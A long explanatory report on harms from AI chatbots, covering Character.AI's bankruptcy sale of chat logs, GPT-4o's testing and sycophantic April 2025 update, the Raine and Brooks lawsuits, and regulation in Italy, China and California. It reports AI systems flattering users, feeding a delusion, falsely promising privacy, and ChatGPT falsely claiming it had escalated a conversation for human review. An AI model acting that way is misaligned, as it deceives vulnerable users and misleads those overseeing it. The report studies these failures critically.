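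This weakens a common defence of early release, that courts can compensate people afterwards, because compensation requires a defendant with money. A company that could never pay for the worst harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, so some people had become rich from the technology before the company ran out of cash.

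### What happens to the conversations

The sale also affects users who never had a complaint. Character.AI holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office told the court that people typically spend two hours a day on the service, and many of their conversations are sensitive.

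Characters had told users that these conversations were private. When a user asked whether anyone would share them, one character replied, "Not without your explicit permission," according to the department's filing (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). A character posing as a therapist made a similar promise to consumer groups testing the service (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). A language model can produce such a sentence because it suits a caring character, regardless of what the company does with its records.

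The company's written policy matters more in court, because American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal information when a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer. Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer, while the Justice Department's office called the policy "ambiguous", according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court, but later ordered one to review the sale. Forty-two attorneys general objected to an earlier $10 million offer from the same buyer. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) explains that the earlier deal depended on a court order to move the chats without asking users for consent again.

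Character.AI says that Smirks and Pangs is buying the service to run it, not to resell its data, and that users' histories will transfer so they can continue their chats. That is a reasonable purpose, and many users would be upset to lose their characters. But users confided in Character.AI, and a different company may soon hold what they wrote. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a venture fund set up Smirks and Pangs only in November.

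Users can still delete their accounts, as the company reminded them in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), so people who hear about the sale in time can undo some of the exposure. That doesn't help people who forgot their accounts years ago, and deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows what data the company used to build its models and whether the company had the right to use that data.

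Deleting all the records could also hurt families who need them as evidence. Garcia could describe her son's conversations in detail because the records survived. It would probably be safest for an independent custodian to keep the records relevant to legal claims and for the company to erase the rest unless a user asks to keep them.

Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts of under-18s or the data associated with them. This protection depends on knowing who is under 18, which the company did not seriously try to establish until late 2025. Someone who used the service at 15 in 2023 is now 18. When it announced the sale, the company did not say whether the new owner would receive the conversations such a user had as a child.

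## GPT-4o, from its release in 2024 to the lawsuits of 2026

Many people came to use ChatGPT as a companion, although OpenAI did not sell it as one. They grew most attached to GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. The first lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users also concern GPT-4o.

### One week in May 2024

OpenAI had recently adopted a Preparedness Framework, under which staff test new models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the framework. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Staff then squeezed the tests into a single week to meet a launch date set by executives, three people told the Washington Post in July 2024 (republished by the Sun Journal). "We basically failed at the process," one of them said.

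A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish the tests, though he conceded that it was "not the best way to do it". His colleagues had rehearsed beforehand, and executives had agreed that if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. That fallback was a sensible safeguard, because the company could keep its launch date even if the results were bad. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

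The single week covered only the tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and worked from early March, about ten weeks before launch, until late June, six weeks after it. Their work may have continued after launch partly because OpenAI had held back some of the model's multimedia features. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, so the public used GPT-4o for twelve weeks without a full account of its tests.

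More time for the same tests would probably not have helped the users who later sued. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did. In the system card, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for its power to persuade and "low" for the other catastrophic risks, and its framework allowed release at those ratings. The card also reports that some early testers talked to the model as if they shared a bond with it, and that OpenAI planned to study emotional reliance further. But the card includes no measure of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. By August 2024, OpenAI had documented the risk that users would become attached, but had not added it to the tests that could stop a release.

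Lawyers in a later lawsuit allege that Altman moved the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more red teaming. The Post's article is evidence that testing was compressed into a week and that employees complained, but Altman's personal role remains an allegation.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. One of them, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how that happened.

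OpenAI updates its models much as it trained InstructGPT, but it scores their answers on several reward signals instead of one, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

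OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the overall scores are:

frank answer = 8 − 3w

flattering answer = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once w exceeds one third. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, by 7.1 to 6.9. After both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, so a team that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

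OpenAI also tested the combined model, and the results generally looked good. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, measured mathematics, coding and chat performance, among other things, but not sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, compared their ratings, preferences and usage, and found that they liked it. This trial was close to circular because it measured the same user approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win.

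Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial had gone well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so they had a good reason to ask the testers what felt off, even though a company that stopped every release over such vague concerns would release very little.

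By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the fault reached a very large number of people in a few days, though nobody knows how many it harmed.

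OpenAI promised to treat faults of personality, honesty and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even if it could not measure them exactly and users liked the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, state known limitations with each update and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. Fortune (2025) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it claimed significant progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance.

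The episode partly supports iterative deployment, since OpenAI found the fault quickly, reversed it and explained it publicly. But one of the main lessons was that OpenAI should have listened to testers it already employed, and it could have adopted most of the new rules before May 2024. OpenAI also wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

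### Raine v. OpenAI

The rollback only restored the previous version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update, after months of confiding in earlier versions. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, and no jury has yet ruled on their claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes the case as the first of its kind against the company.

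The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, describes what they say OpenAI's systems recorded. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. ChatGPT's memory had stored his age. The moderation system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. But the lawyers say the system gave the last photograph he sent a self-harm score of zero.

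The family says none of those flags stopped a conversation. Their lawyers argue that OpenAI could have ended the chats, redirected Adam to help or sent his messages to a human reviewer. They note that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text. The chatbot sometimes offered Adam crisis resources, but the family says it often did not.

If the figures are right, OpenAI's system detected warning signs, but the company had no adequate rule for responding to them. Counting flags per user would have revealed the trend and required no new research. Human review is harder because staff could not read every relevant conversation. OpenAI later estimated that more than a million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. But the company could have started with users it knew were minors and whose flags were increasing.

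The lawyers also object to two changes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. Days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told the model to give users who brought it up a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed self-harm from the category of disallowed content and asked for "extra care" instead. Because of these changes, the family now alleges intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, as it first did. Ostrovsky (2025) explained in Time that this could raise the damages.

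The wording of the rules doesn't establish why OpenAI changed them. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, which is a good reason to keep talking. The lawyers acknowledge that the rules also called for crisis resources. The family will need evidence from inside the company to show that OpenAI made the changes to keep people engaged.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

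The company also argued that any harm came from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use", Futurism reports. In its terms, OpenAI forbids users to ask for advice about self-harm and tells them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth, according to TechSpot. OpenAI says that Adam disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards, but his family disputes this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI also accuses the family's lawyers of quoting the chats selectively.

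The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is serious, because suicide usually has several causes and nobody can know how those months would have gone without a chatbot. The 100 referrals help OpenAI less than they first seem to, because they show that the model often detected the danger but also that the product had no other response after dozens of referrals had failed. The family's lawyers say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but this figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it probably includes messages recommending a helpline.

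The defence based on the terms of use looks weak. California law generally holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could reasonably foresee, and OpenAI had built a filter for self-harm messages before ChatGPT launched.

### The Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for nearly two years to write emails and help with his work, according to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his suit against OpenAI. In May 2025, after the rollback, the chatbot persuaded him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The delusion lasted nearly a month.

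Brooks gave the full record of the conversation, more than a million words, to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes how Brooks, after realising the truth, asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. The chatbot replied that it was escalating the matter, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review. It had done neither, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether the company's systems have flagged a conversation.

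Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. When he asked for someone in safety or legal affairs, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, with no better result. Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who receive an enormous number of messages and often lack the training to help people in crisis.

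This is a direct problem for iterative deployment, which depends on reports of harm reaching people who can act on them. Brooks was an ideal informant because he had recovered and offered a complete record, but OpenAI seems to have learned very little from him at the time. Microsoft had missed the complaints from India in much the same way two and a half years earlier.

Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools over the transcript, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This shows that the company had the means to detect this kind of conversation, but not that anyone there saw a warning in May, because Adler ran the tools afterwards. The transcript is only one case, but it is better evidence than most of what appears in the lawsuits because Adler had the whole conversation rather than excerpts that either side's lawyers had picked.

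### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

When the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short conversations and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". One reason, already seen in Bing Chat, is that a model picks up the tone of its own earlier replies, but there were further reasons in GPT-4o's case.

Developers train and test models mostly on short exchanges, so a conversation that lasts for weeks is unlike almost anything in the model's training. Users can also first set up a pretext, such as a novel or a research project, and the model may then treat an alarming message as part of it. Starting a new chat used to remove the earlier context, but GPT-4o could follow much longer conversations than the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI had turned on a memory feature by default.

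More replies also mean more chances for a safeguard to fail, even if the safeguards do not weaken. The Raines' lawyers say that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, or about 325 replies from the chatbot. If a safeguard failed in one reply in a thousand, there would be a 28 per cent chance of at least one failure each day. Someone who received five replies a day would face a failure about twice a year.

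Tests with single questions show little of this. Edelson PC cites figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, in which GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 100 per cent of single requests for self-harm instructions but only 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. The second set of questions may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a company that saw only the perfect score would have badly underestimated the risk.

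Brooks began to recover after he described his discoveries to Google's Gemini in a new chat and it replied that they were almost certainly not real. But when New York Times reporters had Gemini and Claude continue his existing conversation with ChatGPT, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Although two models and one transcript are not much evidence, the result suggests that the long conversation mattered more than which company's model he used, and that forcing him to start a new chat, as Microsoft's cap on turns did for its users, might have helped him.

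### More than 50 lawsuits

By September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. Thirty new suits and seven from April concern one event, the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, most of them at a school, so the total doesn't show how many separate incidents there were. Months before the attack, OpenAI had reportedly debated whether to tell the police about the killer's messages. It closed her account instead, and she opened another.

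Unlike the Raine case, those suits are about whether staff who had apparently already noticed the danger had to tell anyone. OpenAI is in a stronger position over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

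A single court now handles many of the California cases. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits, including those of Brooks and the Raines, and paused them until a judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI supported this, but the Raines opposed it, perhaps because their case was the oldest and a pause would hurt it most. In July, lawyers told the court that about two dozen claims could soon become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

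Other courts have issued early rulings. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, while a state court considers a case over her death (Daily Journal (2026)). The same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. None of the rulings reported so far sets a trial date or decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

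The courts still have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a dangerous defect even if it was careful, generally applies only to products. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence and show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is closer to the regret argument, which is about what the company should have known and done before release.

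State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one argument filed in eight courts rather than the results of independent investigations.

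The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, safeguards that were easy to get round, and sycophancy that kept people coming back. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. As in the cases against Meta, a state could win on deception or privacy without proving that the product damaged anyone's mental health.

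Private plaintiffs continue to file new claims. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT gave her a plan to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). That claim concerns bad medical advice, a danger OpenAI warned users about the day it launched ChatGPT. It has little to do with flattery or dependence, so a verdict in one of these cases may reveal little about the others.

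### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it replaced the model with GPT-5. Many users found GPT-5 colder and objected so strongly that OpenAI partly restored GPT-4o within 24 hours (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Friend or Tool?*, 2025). Altman said that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying subscribers for another six months.

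OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but at ChatGPT's size that was several hundred thousand people. Thousands signed petitions to keep it. Some described the loss as the death of a friend or partner, and many noticed that it came the day before Valentine's Day.

OpenAI withdrew the faulty update of April 2025 within days, and few people asked for it back. Removing GPT-4o was technically just as simple, because both models ran on OpenAI's own servers, but it was harder in practice because people had spent up to 15 months with the model before OpenAI first tried to remove it. In the two-period model, r, the share of later exposure that a company can prevent, had fallen as users became attached, as Collingridge would have predicted. A company that wants to keep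 a release reversible therefore needs to look for signs of attachment in the first weeks, while the model is still easy to withdraw.

The protests show that some people valued GPT-4o, but not whether it was good for them, because people it had helped and people who had become dependent on it would both object to losing it. OpenAI also could not simply have kept the model's warmth and removed the risk. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites Oxford Internet Institute research that found that training models to be warmer made them less reliable.

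## Italy's halt, China's prior approval and California's later duties

In the lawsuits over GPT-4o, plaintiffs ask courts to judge a release after people have been harmed, but governments can also intervene in the release itself. Italy halted ChatGPT four months after its launch, China required companies to pass an assessment before opening a chatbot to the public, and California wrote its main duties for companies three years after ChatGPT's launch.

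### Italy stops ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card numbers of paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. Ten days later the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer a message without processing it, so OpenAI blocked Italian users.

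The bug prompted the investigation, but the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out wider objections. OpenAI had not properly told people what it did with their data and had shown no legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also had no age filter, although it meant the service for people over 13, so children could receive answers unsuited to their development.

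Most of these objections concern privacy, because the authority enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. That law was already in force, so Italy could act within days while the EU's AI Act was still a draft.

The Garante's leaders met OpenAI's executives by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and OpenAI had to meet the first seven before it could offer ChatGPT in Italy again.

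| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains models on personal data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages |
| Let people object, including those who do not use ChatGPT | 30 April | Added a form for Europeans |
| Correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by email or form and kept studying how to make corrections |
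| Show the privacy notice before sign-up | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on its "legitimate interests" instead |
| Let users keep their chats out of training | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask all users their age | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a declaration |
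| Plan a real age check | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Chose Yoti, an age-checking company, in September |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the authority | 15 May | Placed interviews and notices in newspapers without the authority's agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again that day, 29 days after the order. The new age gate was weak because a child could get past it by lying. It turned away anyone who gave an age under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed.

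In the autumn, OpenAI adopted a much stronger age check from Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or read it from an identity document. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the user had passed. This is good evidence for the regret argument's premise that safeguards were feasible, because Yoti already sold the technology and OpenAI needed less than six months from the April order to arrange it. But OpenAI adopted the system only for users in Italy, which suggests that it acted because of the order.

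### The fine and the Rome court

OpenAI told the authority that the GDPR began to apply only when Europeans discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. OpenAI began work on its data protection assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after launch. (Snap dated its first assessment of My AI the same day, but that was before its launch.)

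In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. The authority found that OpenAI had failed to report the March bug to it, establish a legal basis for training, inform people properly, check users' ages or carry out the agreed information campaign.

Rome's civil court annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a single European base deals with the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian halt, and the Irish regulator recognised it as the company's European base in February 2024. The court held that the Italian regulator should have handed the case to the Irish one at that point.

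PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that the judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

The temporary order therefore achieved more than the fine. It led to an opt-out, a privacy notice and later an age check, all within six months, while three years of further proceedings left no penalty. In early 2025 the authority used the same power again to restrict how the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek used Italians' data, according to Garante (2026). DeepSeek had gained millions of downloads in a few days.

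### What the block did to Italian programmers

The sudden halt let economists compare Italians, who had lost ChatGPT, with people in neighbouring countries who still had it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured how often more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France released a usable version of a program. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by about 50 per cent on the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

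That result is more fragile than it sounds, because releases are rare. The group contained about 960 Italians, about 2.4 per cent of whom would release something on a normal day, so a 50 per cent fall over two days means roughly two dozen fewer releases. The economists found no significant change in broader measures of activity, or among programmers who listed no organisation.

Italians also looked for ways to get round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country, and Google searches in Italy for VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day after the block. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost output while setting up these workarounds.

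The two economists later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 users over four working days before the block and four after it. This time they found no significant change in overall output. Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", a reported bug or request, on a given day. But less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something during the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they struggled to correct, or distracting them.

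Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found a clearer loss. Without ChatGPT, productivity fell by 6.4 per cent and programmers took up new programming languages less often. Beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge software work, which moves through cycles of design, testing and feedback. Theirs is probably the better estimate of the loss from a month's pause, though it too covers only public projects.

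A loss of 6.4 per cent over a four-week block comes to about a day and a quarter of work per programmer. The average includes people who never used ChatGPT and people who got round the block, so someone who relied on it and obeyed the order probably lost more.

Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study in which shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse during the ChatGPT block than those of similar European firms. A month without ChatGPT cannot explain a gap that large. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing an entire month's profit would reduce its value by less than 1 per cent. Shareholders may have feared a long ban or stricter regulation, so the figure is a poor measure of what a short, predictable pause would cost.

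These studies measured only the downsides of the pause. They did not examine whether any child or distressed adult was better off without ChatGPT that April, and a month would have been too short to detect an effect on rare harms.

### China's check before release

China set its rules before its companies opened chatbots to everyone. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public and exempt research and companies' internal use. Article 17 requires a security assessment for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to include any general-purpose chatbot. It also requires the service's provider to file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

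Baidu, China's largest search company, released its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group in March 2023, according to Oman Observer's *China’s Baidu rolls out ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to the public*. Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August. Daily Sabah's *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available* (2023) reports that three other companies opened theirs the same day after getting government approval.

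Ernie Bot therefore opened to the public more than five months after its first release, but only 16 days after the Measures took effect. Most of the delay seems to have come from waiting for the government to write the rules. A Reuters report in ThePrint mentions "regulatory setbacks" and says that Baidu meanwhile built Ernie into its search engine and other products. When Ernie Bot opened, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, looked forward to "massive" human feedback that would improve it quickly, much as OpenAI had in 2022.

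Approvals later became more frequent. Companies had registered 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives a total of 796 by the end of February 2026. That is about 35 new services a month since the end of 2024, so prior approval has not kept chatbots off the Chinese market. It may still have delayed individual products. The totals do not show how long each company waited or how many gave up.

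Chatbot approval has worked very differently from drug approval, which can take years, partly because the Chinese assessment is much easier to pass than a clinical trial.

### What the Chinese assessment tests

When Ernie Bot opened to the public, regulators had not yet published a detailed test. They published one in early 2024, in a technical document that, according to SESEC, set a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. A fuller national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it.

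The standard lists 31 risks. For the assessment, it recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Questions for each | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values", such as subversion and separatism, but also violence, pornography and harmful false information | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
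| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, including harm to physical or mental health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

At least 90 per cent of a model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Harm to health is only one of them, so it may be the subject of as few as 20 questions in 2,000. A chatbot could answer all 20 dangerously, get everything else right and score 99 per cent. A separate bank has at least 500 questions that a chatbot should refuse, but it has to cover only the first two groups of risks. Another 500 questions test whether the chatbot wrongly refuses ordinary questions, including ones about China's political system.

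The political tests affect what users see. When Ernie Bot opened, AFP's reporters asked it about taboo subjects and got state-approved answers or none at all (Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023)).

Chinese rules do give users several other protections that ChatGPT launched without. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires companies to keep minors from becoming over-reliant on chatbots or addicted to them, and it came more than two years before California legislated on this. Article 15 requires an easy way to complain and published time limits for replies, which might have helped Allan Brooks when he wrote to OpenAI's support team. Under the 2025 standard, a service suitable for minors must let guardians limit how long minors use it, and any other service must keep minors out.

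There is little evidence that these rules have made Chinese chatbots safer for their users. In September 2025 CAISI, an American government testing centre, reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. This suggests that political screening need not make the underlying model safer. However, CAISI works for a rival government, and it tested downloaded weights without the filters around DeepSeek's own app, so the result does not show how the Chinese service behaves.

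China has since added rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, regulators issued them in April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. The regulators evidently thought the 2023 rules had not dealt adequately with AI companions, even though companies already needed approval to launch a chatbot.

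### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in autumn 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. One of them, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition probably includes ChatGPT, because the exceptions are for narrower products such as customer-service bots.

Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users at risk to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images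 for minors or urging them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 applies before release in the sense that a company cannot operate a chatbot without the protocol. But the company writes the protocol, and no official has to approve it or see evidence that it works. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made, which will not show whether the referrals helped anyone.

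SB 243 might have made more difference in one of the two best-known deaths than in the other. Character.AI had no helpline message when Sewell Setzer died, and the law would have required one. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, so a protocol that relied on referrals might have changed very little. He was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, so he would have seen the law's reminders about once a day.

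SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments in each report. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Outside estimates put GPT-3.5's training at well under a tenth of the threshold, so the law would not have applied to ChatGPT's launch.

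SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage, so a thousand separate suicides would not count. A company must disclose its assessment, but it chooses its own standard and does not have to prove to the state that the model is safe.

California came closer to demanding such proof with AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed on the day he signed SB 243. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom objected that it might amount to a total ban for minors. That was a fair reading, since no company could guarantee that a language model would never encourage self-harm, but lawmakers could have set a maximum failure rate in long test conversations instead.

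### Proposals in Washington and duties in Europe

Some members of Congress want to go further than California. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system until they had joined a federal testing programme, which is closer to China's prior approval. The GUARD Act, introduced a month later, would make chatbot companies verify ages and bar minors from AI companions. It deals more directly with the harms in the lawsuits than the earlier bill does.

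In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. He also asked for a federal law that would override them but leave state child-safety protections in place. Such a law would be more likely to override SB 53 than SB 243.

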